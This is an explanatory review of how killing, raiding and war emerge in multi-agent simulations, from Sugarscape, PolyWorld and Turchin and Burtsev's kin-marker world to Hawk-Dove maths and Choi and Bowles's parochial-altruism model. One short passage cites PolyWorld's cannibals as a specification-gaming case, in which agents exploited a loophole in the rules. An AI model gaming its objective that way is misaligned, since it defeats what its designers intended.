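# Emergent violence and warfare in multi-agent simulations: what studies have found and how it depends on the design of the environment

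## What are these simulations, and when is the violence in them emergent?

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) filled a simulated landscape with thousands of simple agents that had no goal and earned no reward. The agents could eat, breed and kill. Those that could see came to attack only occasionally, but made about three kills for every four attacks.

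A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which many separate agents share an environment and each acts on the little it can perceive around it. Researchers set the environment and the rules, then observe what the agents do. Social scientists use these programs to study wealth, segregation or the spread of disease, biologists use them to study evolution, and machine-learning researchers use them to see what skills agents pick up from one another. Most have nothing to do with fighting, but in a fair number the agents end up robbing or killing each other. These simulations are useful for studying violence because a programmer can change one condition, such as the amount of food or the length of spears, and run the world again, which is impossible with human history. This control is also a reason to be suspicious of the results, because the programmer decided that attacks could kill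 agents.

### Where the agents' behaviour comes from

The oldest method is to write the agents' behaviour rules by hand. For example, each agent might look around, find the spot with the most food and go there. The rules never change, and researchers study what several hundred of these agents do together.

Agents' behavior can also evolve. Each agent has a policy, usually a small neural network, which is a set of numbers that determines how the agent responds to what it perceives. An agent that gathers enough food makes a copy of itself with small random changes to those numbers. No one scores the agents. Selection happens because agents that starve leave no copies, so the traits of those that thrive become common. PolyWorld, an artificial-life program of the 1990s, and the simulated world of Bejjani and colleagues both work this way.

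Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward, defined by the designer, in place of survival. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In Gathering, a game built at the AI company DeepMind, agents earned reward only for collecting apples, but each also had a beam that could temporarily remove a rival from the game.

The newest agents run on a large language model. Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (2026), used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. At each decision, the model received a text listing the agent's position, food store and recent history, the free cells in view and the agents nearby, and returned one action: move, stay, reproduce or attack. If the response made no sense, the program treated it as "stay". The model isn't trained during such a simulation,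 so the behaviour comes from what the model learned from its training text and from the wording of the prompt.

What we can infer from an attack depends on how the agent acquired its behavior. If evolved agents keep attacking over many generations, attacking has probably helped them reproduce. If trained agents keep attacking, it has probably increased their reward. A language-model agent may attack even when attacking doesn't benefit it, simply because the text it was trained on makes an attack a plausible next move. A claim that violence benefits these agents therefore needs separate evidence.

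### Sugarscape: a combat rule against an attack action

Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*, is the best-known of the hand-written worlds. Its agents live on a 50-by-50 grid with two regions rich in "sugar", which grows back after an agent eats it. Each agent burns sugar at its own rate, sees a certain distance in the four main directions, and dies when its sugar runs out. In the basic version, it moves to the free cell in view that has the most sugar. Epstein and Axtell then added options, including combat and tribes. Each agent carries a string of zeros and ones, and whichever digit is in the majority determines whether it belongs to the Red or Blue tribe.

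Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, rewrote the whole system in a formal language, and his account shows how little the combat rule leaves open. On its turn an agent does the following:

1. It looks along the four directions as far as its vision reaches.
2. It strikes out every cell that holds a member of its own tribe, and every cell that holds a richer member of the other tribe.
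3. It values each remaining cell at the sugar lying there plus, if a victim stands on it, the victim's store up to a cap called α.
4. It strikes out cells where it would be open to retaliation.
5. It goes to the nearest of the most valuable cells and collects. If another agent stood there, that agent is dead.

An agent has 20 units of sugar, and the cap α is 10. It sees an empty cell with 4 units and a cell with 1 unit, occupied by a member of the other tribe who holds 15. The empty cell is worth 4, and the occupied one is worth 1 + 10 = 11, because the cap limits what the agent can take from the victim. Killing the occupant would leave the agent with 31 units, so the rule excludes that cell if another member of the victim's tribe within range holds 31 or more. Otherwise the agent must kill the occupant, because the rule sends it to the cell with the higher value.

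Epstein and Axtell programmed the individual act of killing into Sugarscape, so *The Gods of Sugarscape* (Peterson, 1996), an early magazine account, is misleading when it says that "inevitably, there arises a primitive kind of combat". Peterson also reports that some versions of the rule quickly produced strictly segregated colonies, each keeping to its own sugar peak, and that in others one tribe wiped out the other. It is fair to call these outcomes emergent, because nothing in the rule's five steps specifies segregation or extermination.

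Kehoe found that the original book's wording of the Sugarscape combat rule leaves unclear whether an agent checks for retaliation from its current cell or from the cell it would move to. The rule also gives no instruction for an agent with no safe cell to move to. Kehoe had such agents stay put, but he mentions another reading in which they attack despite the risk of retaliation. Two programmers following the same book could therefore build versions of Sugarscape with different amounts of violence.

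An attack action works differently because the rules don't require agents to use it. In the world of Bejjani and colleagues, an agent's network chooses among nine actions: rest, three kinds of movement, three kinds of eating (one for each resource), reproduction, and attack. A mutation can make attacks more or less frequent, and a lineage can go without ever attacking.

### Three tests

Violence in a simulation is emergent when the agent gets no reward for the harm itself, no rule requires the harm, and the agent can get what it needs peacefully.

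The first test does not rule out loot. If a killer gets food, the reward is for the food, and it would be the same if the killer had picked that food up off the ground. The distinction is less clear in Sugarscape, where killing and feeding are a single act because the victim's sugar passes to the killer at the moment of death. In the world of Bejjani and colleagues, the dead agent's resources fall onto the cell where it stood, and the killer still has to walk over and eat them, though another agent may get there first. This separates the harm from the reward more clearly, so it gives better evidence that agents have connected the two. That world passes all of these tests.

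Other simulations do not pass every test. Some reinforcement-learning set-ups fail immediately because they make capturing other agents the task. Sugarscape's combat rule fails the second test, and in practice the third as well, because peaceful moves exist but the rule does not let the agent prefer them. Several evolutionary models of war between groups are intermediate cases. The modeller specifies how a war starts and what the winners take, and evolution determines only how many individuals are willing to fight.

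The language-model simulation by Moroni and colleagues is hard to classify. It is a modified Sugarscape in which agents can gather sugar, attacking is optional, and no score rewards a kill. But every agent carries a heritable number as a marker of kinship, and the researchers tell it in the prompt that a larger difference between its number and a neighbour's raises the propensity to aggression on both sides. No agent is ordered to attack, but each is told what makes it more aggressive. The simulation therefore passes the second test only technically, even though the hint turned out to explain less than 0.1% of the variation in attack decisions.

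The third test, whether agents have a peaceful alternative, can be met to different degrees. As free food runs out, fewer agents can survive peacefully, and none can once the only food left is inside other agents. Results about violence under extreme scarcity are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much food agents could get peacefully.

### Competition, exclusion, predation, raid, war

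Agents can harm each other just by competing for the same supply. In the basic Sugarscape, which has no combat, some agents accumulate large stocks of sugar while others starve. Exclusion from a resource goes further, because one agent drives off or disables another to keep the food for itself. Agents in Gathering do this with a beam that doesn't kill. Predation means killing another agent and consuming what it was made of or carried. Bejjani and colleagues call their agents' behavior "basic" predation.

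In a raid, members of one group attack another group to take something, and they would succeed even if they killed no one. The classic human example is stealing livestock. Some simulations model herding societies, and *The Evolution of Tribalism* (Seltzer, 2019) includes a model of conflict between groups under pastoralism.

The evolutionary literature has a definition of war that suits simulations well. *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki, 2024) defines war as "intergroup coalitionary killings", in which individuals acting as part of a coalition, or with its support, try to kill members of another social group. The definition does not require weapons, fortifications, a large number of victims or a particular motive. It covers humans, chimpanzees, wolves, meerkats, banded mongooses and some ants, but not coyotes or bonobos.

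Some anthropologists also require social substitutability, meaning that the attackers target any member of the other group rather than a particular person they have a quarrel with. Opponents reply that this mixes a question about minds and customs into a question about behaviour, and Glowacki leaves the condition out. Leaving it out is much more workable for simulated agents, because a network with a few thousand weights has no motives an observer could ask about, but the observer can record who killed whom and whether the killers acted together.

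This definition of war is also stricter than everyday usage. The subtitle of Peterson's article lists "war" among the things Sugarscape displays. Agents in Sugarscape kill only members of other tribes, but each agent chooses its own best cell and moves there alone, so the coalition that the definition requires is missing. The predators in the study by Bejjani and colleagues have neither coalitions nor groups.

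### How to count violence

The simplest measure of violence is attacks per agent, the number of attacks in a given period divided by the number of agents alive. It needs a baseline, because attacks can be frequent before anything has evolved. At the start of an evolutionary run the networks are random, and an agent that chooses at random among nine actions attacks on about one step in nine. A lasting rise or fall from that rate suggests that the behaviour has evolved.

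Kills per attack is meant to show whether agents aim their attacks, but it can mislead when agents are crowded together. In the simulation by Bejjani and colleagues, an attack hits everything in a three-by-three square of cells in front of the attacker. They found that blind agents sometimes reached high kill rates when they had bunched up in one place, where even a random attack hits someone.

Neither figure is adjusted for how often agents meet. Suppose agents in one world stand next to each other 100 times and attack 30 times, while those in another do so 1,000 times and attack 100 times. The second world has more attacks in total, but its agents attack at only 10% of opportunities, compared with 30% in the first. Moroni and colleagues therefore divide attacks by the opportunities to attack, and they fault an earlier language-model study for reporting attack rates without separating the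 opportunity to attack from the decision to attack. This adjustment matters most when comparing levels of scarcity or crowding, because they change how often agents meet as well as how they behave.

The last measure is the share of deaths that are killings, which can be compared with the share in animals and human societies. It also depends on how many deaths have other causes. If 100 of 1,000 deaths are killings, the share is 10%, but if a famine starves another 1,000, it falls to 5% even though the number of killings is the same. Violence can still be important when the share is low. Glowacki points out that war can shape how a species evolves even when it is rare, with years between lethal raids.

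Chance strongly affects any single run, so researchers repeat each set-up with different seeds (random starting values). Bejjani and colleagues plot four seeds for each condition in their attack figures, and Moroni and colleagues ran ten.

### The Hawk-Dove game

A small mathematical model is the standard way to predict how much fighting will occur when fighting brings in food but can also end in injury. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species often threaten each other but seldom fight to the end. The online lesson *The Hawk-Dove Game* works through the mathematics.

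Two individuals meet over a prize worth V. Each plays Hawk (fight for it) or Dove (give way to a fighter, share with another Dove). If two Hawks meet they fight, each wins half the time, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C. The average payoffs to the individual in the left-hand column are:

| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

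Let p be the share of Hawks in the population. A Hawk then earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average, and a Dove earns (1 − p)V/2. The Hawk's average minus the Dove's is (V − pC)/2. This is positive when p is below V/C, so the Hawks' share grows, and negative when p is above V/C, so their share shrinks. When V is smaller than C, the population therefore settles at p = V/C. When V is at least C, Hawks do better as long as any Doves remain, so everybody ends up fighting.

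With V = 4 and C = 10, the equilibrium is 4/10, or 40% Hawks. A Hawk then earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 and a Dove earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so neither gains by switching. If only 20% were Hawks, a Hawk would earn 2.6 and a Dove 1.6, so Hawks would spread. The equilibrium is the same if every individual fights 40% of the time, rather than 40% of individuals always fighting. This mixed strategy also resists invasion, because it earns more against any other strategy than that strategy earns against itself. If the rest of the population fights with probability q, the advantage is C(p − q)²/2 per meeting, where p = 0.4.

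In a population with 40% Hawks, 16% of meetings (0.4 × 0.4) end in a fight, because both parties have to be Hawks. Each member earns an average of 1.2 per meeting, compared with 2 in a population of Doves. But peace among Doves does not last, because a single Hawk among them would earn 4. The model includes no preference for fighting and no reward for fighting itself.

The formula also predicts that if food becomes scarcer and the prize is worth more, say V = 8, the share of Hawks doubles to 80%. If fights become more dangerous instead, say C = 20 with V back at 4, the share halves to 20%. Both predictions assume that a fighter runs the same risk as its opponent, which is often untrue in simulated worlds. In the world of Moroni and colleagues, an attacker does risk its life, because the agent with more sugar nearly always wins and neither can see how much the other has. In Sugarscape, an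 attacker targets only poorer agents and always wins, so C is zero and only the check for retaliation limits the killing.

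## Do evolving agents with no goal but survival come to kill each other?

The Hawk-Dove game starts with two predefined strategies and predicts how common each will become. In an evolving simulation, the designer instead supplies senses, a list of possible actions and a source of food. Fighting becomes a strategy only if mutations connect some sense to the attack action and the agents with that connection leave more offspring. In three such simulations, built between the 1990s and 2025, agents came to rob or kill each other, though for different reasons. In one of them, the killing may have been largely a side effect of crowding.

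### PolyWorld and its cannibals

Yaeger (1994), in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, described PolyWorld, a program he wrote at Apple Computer. It simulates a flat plain, sometimes with barriers across it, where food grows in random places. The larger runs held more than 300 organisms with up to about 200 neurons each. A workstation of the time needed 13 seconds to compute one time step, so 500 generations took about a week.

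Each organism sees a strip of coloured pixels showing the view from its own position. This strip, the organism's energy level and a random number feed into its neural network. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of its field of view, and the brightness of a patch on the front of its body. Genes determine the network's layout and bodily traits such as size and strength. The network's connections change during life through Hebbian learning, a rule that strengthens the link between two neurons when they are active together.

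An organism can attack only while it overlaps its victim and its fighting neuron's activity is above a threshold. The victim's energy loss depends on the product of the attacker's fighting-neuron activity, energy, strength and size. Large, strong organisms therefore do more damage, but they also burn more energy all the time.

Yaeger gave every organism two energy accounts. Eating fills both and activity drains both, but an attack drains only the one he called health-energy. An organism whose health-energy reaches zero dies, and its body becomes a piece of food containing whatever energy was left in the other account. If a victim has 80 units in each account, an attacker has to destroy 80 units of health-energy to kill it, and the body still contains 80 units of food. With a single account, killing the victim would have destroyed the energy the attacker could have eaten. Yaeger had planned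 for predation from the start, and keeping the accounts separate made prey worth eating.

Early in a run, survival was not quite the only goal. Random organisms often die out before they learn to feed and breed, so the program could add new ones whenever the population fell below a minimum. It bred some of these from a table of the "fittest" organisms so far, which it scored on eating, mating, moving, living out a full life span and dying with energy in reserve. Fighting earned no points. The scores stopped mattering once a population could sustain itself, and some runs never needed them. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes a later version that removed another intervention, a function that killed organisms when the population reached its maximum. In that version, all behaviour uses more energy as the population grows.

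Yaeger named several "species" for their behavior, without checking how they differed genetically. The "indolent cannibals" hardly moved. They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, fought and killed them, and ate the dead. They were most common in early runs, in which parents did not have to give any of their own energy to their offspring.

Suppose, for illustration, that a newborn starts life with 50 units of energy. If its parents supply none of it, each birth adds 50 units to the world, and whoever kills and eats the child can collect them. If each parent has to give up 25 units, eating the child returns no more than the parents put in, and they have also spent energy on mating and fighting. A family that lives on its own children then loses energy over time. (PolyWorld also let the user set a minimum amount of food for every carcass, so a high minimum could have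 restored some of the energy gain.) After Yaeger made parents supply the energy, cannibals appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where organisms that steer badly tend to collect.

The cannibals later became a stock example of a program exploiting a loophole. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of such cases, describes a species that mated mainly to produce children it could eat or use as mates to produce more. Yaeger himself had concluded that the main benefit of the lifestyle was a ready supply of mates, because the cannibals still evolved when he removed the food that dead organisms normally leave behind.

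This changes what the free-birth rule explains. The rule probably made it easy to breed in one place, whether or not the organisms ate their young, because a pair could keep producing children with full energy, and each child was a potential mate. The killing may then have been mostly a by-product of crowding, since organisms in a heap constantly overlap and any activity in one's fighting neuron hurts another. Yaeger did not test this, but it would explain why the violence continued when killing no longer provided food.

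PolyWorld also produced fighting that looks more like a response to circumstances. In some runs, organisms sped away when attacked, and in others they fought back, which uses less energy than fighting all the time. In a world with deadly edges, a species of "dervishes" evolved that avoided the edges by turning rapidly. Some dervish populations fought more than others. An organism's body looks redder the more active its fighting neuron is, so Yaeger could see waves of fighting pass through several populations. The amount of fighting varied most along the boundaries between populations. Within a population, most organisms soon settled on a similar level of fighting. This reminded him of Tit-for-Tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other party defects and then defecting in return.

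That comparison rests on the colours on a screen. Yaeger published no counts of attacks, and he wrote that his graphical tools were meant more to build intuition than to support detailed measurement. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) also calls his results qualitative, and says that PolyWorld's organisms can affect each other only through the short list of behaviours he gave them. PolyWorld is good evidence that killing can appear and persist without a reward for it, but weak evidence that selection favoured the killing. One experiment Yaeger hoped to see would count attacks by how genetically different the attacker and victim were.

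### Attacking strangers and sparing kin

Twelve years later, Turchin and Burtsev (2006) took up a version of that question in *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles*, published in *Nature*. They objected that game theory gives clear results only because it assumes simple payoffs and a handful of possible strategies. They wanted to see which strategies would evolve if agents had only elementary senses and actions.

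*The Evolution of Cooperation*, a post on the blog The Panda's Thumb, describes the agents' world as a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Opposite edges join, so there are no corners where agents that steer badly can collect. Each cell receives a fixed amount of food at regular intervals and can hold any number of agents. An agent senses food and other agents in its own cell and in the cells ahead, to the left and to the right, but not behind. It also senses how much it has in reserve. A network with a single layer of connections links these senses to its actions.

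The first agents ate if there was food in their cell, moved forward if there was food ahead, and otherwise divided in two. All other connections in their networks had a weight of zero, so no agent attacked until mutations had linked some sense to the attack action. This makes the result easier to interpret than one from a world that starts with random networks, because attackers could become common only by evolving. Attackers benefit by taking their victims' resources.

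Every agent also carries a marker of ten numbers, which its offspring inherit. Agents can sense the distance between their own marker and another agent's. If two markers are the same except in two places, where they differ by 3 and by 4, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A small distance suggests a relative. Turchin and Burtsev ran the simulation with markers that agents could sense and with markers that they couldn't, and different strategies evolved:

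| Strategy | Can agents sense markers? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | No | Never attacks, and tries to get away from agents it sees |
| Hawk | No | Crosses into other cells to attack, and takes the victim's resources |
| Bourgeois | No | Stays in its own cell, attacks intruders and ignores its neighbours |
| Cooperative dove | Yes | Leaves cells that hold similar agents so as not to compete with them, and ignores strangers |
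| Raven | Yes | Leaves cells that hold similar agents, and attacks strangers |
| Starling | Yes | Shares a cell with similar agents, and they attack intruders together |

Without markers, the outcome depended on each cell's carrying capacity, the number of agents its food could support. Below a critical food supply, a cell could not sustain an agent that stayed in it, and only doves and hawks evolved. Above that level, the bourgeois strategy came to dominate.

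The Hawk-Dove payoffs suggest why. Suppose again that the prize is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 10, and that each agent owns the disputed food in half of its meetings and intrudes in the other half. A Bourgeois fights as owner and gives way as intruder. Two of them never fight each other, and each gets 4 as owner and nothing as intruder, for an average of 2. A Hawk among them gets 4 as owner but loses an average of 3 as intruder, because the owner fights back. Its overall average is 0.5 and a Dove's is 1, so neither can spread in a population of Bourgeois. This is only an analogy, because the simulation had no fixed prize or penalty for injury, but it shows that the strategy works only if an agent has a home worth staying in.

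With markers, poor cells still supported ravens, which live apart from their kin and rob strangers. Starlings evolved only where a cell could feed several agents at once. Violence therefore persisted in this world when food was more plentiful, but it could take a different form, in which residents defended a place instead of roaming in search of victims.

The starlings' defence does not need an agent to organise it. A new agent starts life in its parent's cell with its parent's marker, so a family builds up wherever there is enough food. An intruder competes with all of them and may rob them. If a mutation makes an agent attack when it senses a stranger in its cell, every relative that inherits the mutation will attack the same intruder, even though they can't signal to each other.

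Kin selection, one of the theories Turchin and Burtsev set out to test, could explain why an agent takes part when it could leave the fighting to its relatives. A gene for helping relatives spreads when rb > c, where c is what the helper loses, b is what the relatives gain in total, and r is how closely they are related. Suppose an agent loses 2 units by joining the defence and saves 1 unit for each of 5 relatives. Each agent here has a single parent, and family members are almost copies of one another, so r is nearly 1. That makes rb about 5, which exceeds the loss of 2. In a cell that can feed only one agent, there are no relatives to save, which fits the absence of starlings from poor cells.

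A lineage could in principle cheat by keeping the family marker while robbing family members. Such a robber would do well at first, but its offspring would inherit both the marker and the habit, start life in the same cell, and rob each other. This probably limits how far the cheating can spread.

The ravens cooperate by leaving each other alone. They don't hunt together, though the abstract's phrase "cooperative attack and defence" may suggest that they do. Because a raven spares its kin, it has fewer possible victims than a hawk in the same place. The ability to recognise kin changed whom agents attacked, but these strategies are not evidence that it made the world more violent.

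Packs of attackers, which would have been called wolves, never evolved. According to The Panda's Thumb, this was probably because agents had no action that let them travel as a group. Their absence therefore doesn't show whether hunting in packs would have been advantageous. Turchin and Burtsev did not program the strategies in advance, which is emphasized on the blog and is the study's main strength. They did, however, supply the attack action, the rule that attackers collect the loot, and a sense that measures kinship directly.

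### Killing by sight

Bejjani and colleagues gave their agents no such sense of kinship, but their simulation was far larger. Their biggest map had 1024 by 1024 cells and held an average of about 63,000 agents when the agents could see and 23,000 when they could not.

The rules for resources explain why killing can benefit an agent there. An agent needs water, energy and biomass. The total amount of biomass never changes, every agent needs a fixed amount to exist, and none can reproduce until it has collected enough extra for a child. In the large world with sighted agents, living agents held about 37% of all biomass at any time. When an agent dies, its biomass returns to the ground, where others can collect it to make offspring. Energy also grows only on free biomass, so a killing adds a little to the future food supply.

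All the agents in the attack experiments sensed their own condition, the resources in their own cell and the compass direction they faced. Sighted agents also saw the 7 by 7 cells around them, including the colours of other agents. The table gives averages over four runs for each kind of agent and each map.

| Map | Sighted: share of steps spent attacking | Sighted: kills per attack | Blind: share of steps spent attacking | Blind: kills per attack |
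|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 6.5% | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 256 × 256 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 2.1% | 0.69 |
| 128 × 128 | 1.1% | 0.78 | 14.8% | 0.85 |

On the largest map, blind agents attacked more than four times as often as sighted ones but made a third as many kills per attack. Random networks would be expected to attack on one step in nine, and both groups attacked less often than that, so evolution made these agents less aggressive than they were at the start. Bejjani and colleagues interpret the sighted agents' rare but accurate attacks as a sign of specialised predation.

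The contrast between blind and sighted agents fades as the maps get smaller. The blind agents' 14.8% on the smallest map comes from a single run, in which the attack rate rose sharply as the population died out. In the other three runs, blind agents attacked in about 1.1% of steps, the same as sighted agents, and killed slightly more per attack. The researchers warn that they can't easily tell what causes high kill rates among blind agents. Bunching is one possible cause. Blind agents often clustered in the corners of the map, as PolyWorld's cannibals did, while sighted agents almost never bunched up, possibly because they had evolved to avoid one another.

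Crowding also makes the large-map figures hard to compare. The 63,000 sighted agents lived on about a million cells, or 6 agents per 100 cells. An attack hits nine cells, so an attack in a random direction would kill about 0.54 agents if the population were evenly distributed. Sighted agents killed 0.73 per attack. For the much sparser blind population, the same calculation gives 0.20, and they killed 0.24. Both kinds of agent did somewhat better than chance, and most of the threefold gap between them can come from the sighted world being nearly three times as crowded. The estimate is rough. If sighted agents keep away from one another, a random attack would kill fewer than 0.54 and their aim is better than it looks. Even so, kills per attack is much weaker evidence of skill than it appears from the raw figures.

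The lower attack rate of the sighted agents on the large maps is better supported, but killing was still common among them. Multiplying the attack rate by the kills per attack gives about 11 killings per 1,000 agents per step, compared with 15 or 16 among the blind agents. In a population of 63,000, that is nearly 700 deaths per step. An agent that faced no other danger would live about 90 steps on average, in a simulation that runs for up to two million steps.

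How far the agents could see also mattered. On the 512 by 512 map, agents that saw only 3 by 3 cells behaved much like blind ones, while a 9 by 9 view gave results close to those for 7 by 7. This is probably because an attack lands on a square that extends three cells ahead of the agent. A 3 by 3 view centred on the agent covers only the nearest row of that square. A 7 by 7 view covers all of it, so the agent can see whether anyone is standing where the attack will land.

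Larger maps gave more consistent results. On the largest one, the four blind populations attacked in 5.4% to 7.6% of steps, compared with 0.5% to 3.3% on the 256 by 256 map. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, explains in an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), that an early accident is less likely to wipe out a large population, so behaviours have more time to take hold. The team also found that a big world does not simply behave like the average of many small ones. But they tested this on long foraging trips, in a world where agents could not attack, so the result is stronger evidence for the general claim about size than for the claim about predation.

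### Predators, robbers and defenders

Predation is most plausible in the simulation by Bejjani and colleagues, but the researchers do not report how often killers eat their victims' remains. Killing a neighbour could also benefit an agent by removing a competitor for nearby food, or an agent that would otherwise have attacked first. Agents attacked less when the researchers made attacks weaker, but we would expect that under any of these explanations. Counting what killers do in the few steps after a kill would help to distinguish between the explanations.

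PolyWorld's cannibals ate the agents they killed. But they also evolved when dead agents provided no food, so predation describes their behavior but doesn't fully explain it.

The ravens come close to raiding, since they take resources from outsiders and spare their own kin, but each raven attacks alone. The starlings come closest to group conflict, because several agents with a common marker attack an outsider at the same time. They therefore have the coalition and the group boundary that Glowacki's definition of war requires. The definition also requires that the attackers try to kill, and it is doubtful whether driving a robber out of a cell counts. Starlings never attack another family at its home.

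The other two worlds also had heritable markers, so a lack of markers cannot explain any difference in group conflict. Agents in the simulation of Bejjani and colleagues inherit a colour that others can see, and PolyWorld's organisms inherit a shade of green. Neither study tested whether agents chose their victims by colour. Hiding the colours in half of the runs, as Turchin and Burtsev did with their markers, would show whether these sighted agents spare their relatives.

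Besides recognition, an expedition against another group requires the attackers to leave home together and stay together. Bejjani and colleagues' agents have no memory, so they can't carry a plan from one step to the next. Models of war between groups avoid this problem by writing the joint attack into the rules.

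## When do raiding and war between groups evolve?

Even when the rules of a simulation allow a whole group to attack at once, war can pose a collective-action problem, because each member may do better by staying at home. Suppose a group of 26 could win land worth 52 units of food, or 2 units per member, and each extra fighter raises the chance of victory by 4 percentage points. Someone who joins the attack adds 0.04 × 52 = 2.08 units to the group's expected gain, but the fighter's own share of that is only 0.08 units. If the fighter can expect to lose 1 unit through the risk of injury or death, the group gains about twice what the fighter loses, but every member is better off leaving the fight to the others.

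The starlings in Turchin and Burtsev's simulation avoid the problem because their companions are nearly identical to them. Most groups of people or other mammals include many members who are only distantly related. Tooby and Cosmides (1988), in *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations*, argued that fighting in coalitions evolved because it gave participants access to disputed resources, but noted that far fewer species do it than their social conditions would suggest. Five models published between 2007 and 2022 offer explanations of how fighters could nevertheless spread.

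### Altruism and hostility together

The best-known answer comes from Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. They gave each simulated individual two genes. One determines whether it is an altruist, who pays a cost to benefit its own group. The other determines whether it is parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. This gives four types:

| | Parochial | Tolerant |
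|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Contributes to the group and fights in its wars | Contributes to the group and benefits from peaceful contact with outsiders, but does not fight |
| Non-altruist | Contributes nothing and provokes hostility, but does not fight | Contributes nothing, benefits from peaceful contact with outsiders and does not fight |

Only parochial altruists fight, because tolerant individuals have no quarrel with outsiders and non-altruists won't risk their lives for the group.

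Within a group, altruism and parochialism both put individuals at a disadvantage. Each altruist bears a cost c to produce a benefit b, which all n members share equally. Choi and Bowles chose values for which b > c > b/n, so a contribution benefits the group as a whole but leaves the contributor worse off. With c = 0.01, b = 0.02 and n = 26, an altruist gets back less than 0.001 of the 0.01 it gives up. Parochial individuals miss out on trade and shared risk with friendly neighbours. A tolerant individual gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the neighbouring group, or up to 0.026 in total, which is more than twice the cost of altruism.

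Neither trait alone can make up for these losses. A group of tolerant altruists is good for its members, but it leaves no more offspring than any other group because Choi and Bowles kept group size fixed in peacetime. Parochial non-altruists damage relations with neighbouring groups but won't fight them. A group can expand only by conquest, which requires members with both traits.

*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), by Choi and Bowles, describes the simulation step by step. The simulation has 20 groups of 26 individuals, starts with no altruists and no parochials, and runs for 50,000 generations. In each generation, every group meets another group. Suppose one group has 60% parochial altruists and 40% tolerant non-altruists, and its neighbour has 30% parochial altruists and 70% tolerant non-altruists.

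1. The chance of a hostile meeting is 1 minus the product of the two tolerant shares, or 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%.
2. A hostile meeting turns into a war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of fighters, which is 30%. The overall chance of war is therefore about 22%.
3. The group with more fighters wins with probability ½ + ½ × 0.3 = 65%. Otherwise there is a draw.
4. Each fighter on either side dies with probability 14%. If there is a winner, each remaining member of the losing group dies with probability 2.5 × 0.3 = 75%.
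5. Offspring of the winners take the places of the dead in both groups.

The last step lets fighters spread. Their share of their own group shrinks, but their group can settle its children on conquered land. The rule about when wars start also helps them, because evenly matched groups don't fight. Parochial altruists therefore mostly fight, and defeat, groups with fewer of their own type, so the gains from victory go disproportionately to other parochial altruists. An individual fighter would still usually leave more offspring by switching to another type, even though switching would make its group more likely to lose.

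The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of individuals are altruists, about 15% are parochial, and only 4% are both, while 24% of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, about 85% are altruists, about 85% are parochial, and two-thirds are both, while three-quarters of meetings between groups are hostile. After a long period in either state, chance events can tip the population into the other without any change in the simulation's rules. The shift can take less than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

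Wars are most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40% to 70% of the population. Above that level, groups have similar numbers of fighters, so hostile meetings turn into wars less often. Choi and Bowles wrote this apparent deterrence into the rules, on the grounds that humans and other primates avoid costly fights between equals. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether evolved agents would learn to avoid such fights.

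The results also depend on how many of the losers are killed. When Choi and Bowles increased the losses among a defeated group's members, parochial altruists became more common and more individuals died in war. Raising the death rate of fighters first increased the share of individuals who died in war, then reduced it because too few fighters survived to start new wars. In a variant where surviving fighters killed fewer of the losers and mated with the rest, selection favoured parochial altruism even more strongly because the fighters became the parents.

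### Starting wars and fighting hard

Choi and Bowles's fighters need both genes, so their model can't easily separate the willingness to start a war from the willingness to fight well in one. *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (Lehmann and Feldman, 2008) treats these as different traits. Belligerence in a group's males raises the chance that the group attacks another, and bravery raises its chance of winning any battle it is in. Both traits lower the individual's fitness, defined as its expected number of surviving, mated offspring.

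Instead of running simulations, they calculated when each trait would spread in a very large population of groups connected by migration. Let N be the number of adult males in a group, m the probability that a young individual moves to another group, and ω the attackers' chance of winning. When groups are fairly large and the winners completely replace the losers, their condition for belligerence simplifies to

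C/B < 2ω(1 − m) / [N × m(2 − m)]

Here C is the fitness cost to an individual, and B is how much the trait would raise the group's chance of attacking if all its males had it. For bravery, B is the increase in the chance of winning, and the top of the fraction becomes 4(1 − m). With ω = 0.5, the highest ratios of cost to benefit at which each trait can spread are:

| Males per group | Migration | Belligerence | Bravery |
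|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 25% | 0.03 | 0.14 |

For example, if making all 25 males in a group belligerent would raise the chance of an attack by 10 percentage points, the trait spreads as long as it lowers each male's fitness by less than 1.9%. Doubling the group size halves this limit, and increasing migration from 10% to 25% reduces it by nearly two-thirds.

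Bravery can spread despite a larger fitness loss to the individual than belligerence can, because it helps the group both when attacking and when defending. Belligerence helps only if the attack succeeds. The largest loss at which bravery can still spread is 2/ω times that for belligerence, which is four times in the table and never less than twice. This suggests that evolution could produce groups that fight hard in wars but seldom start them.

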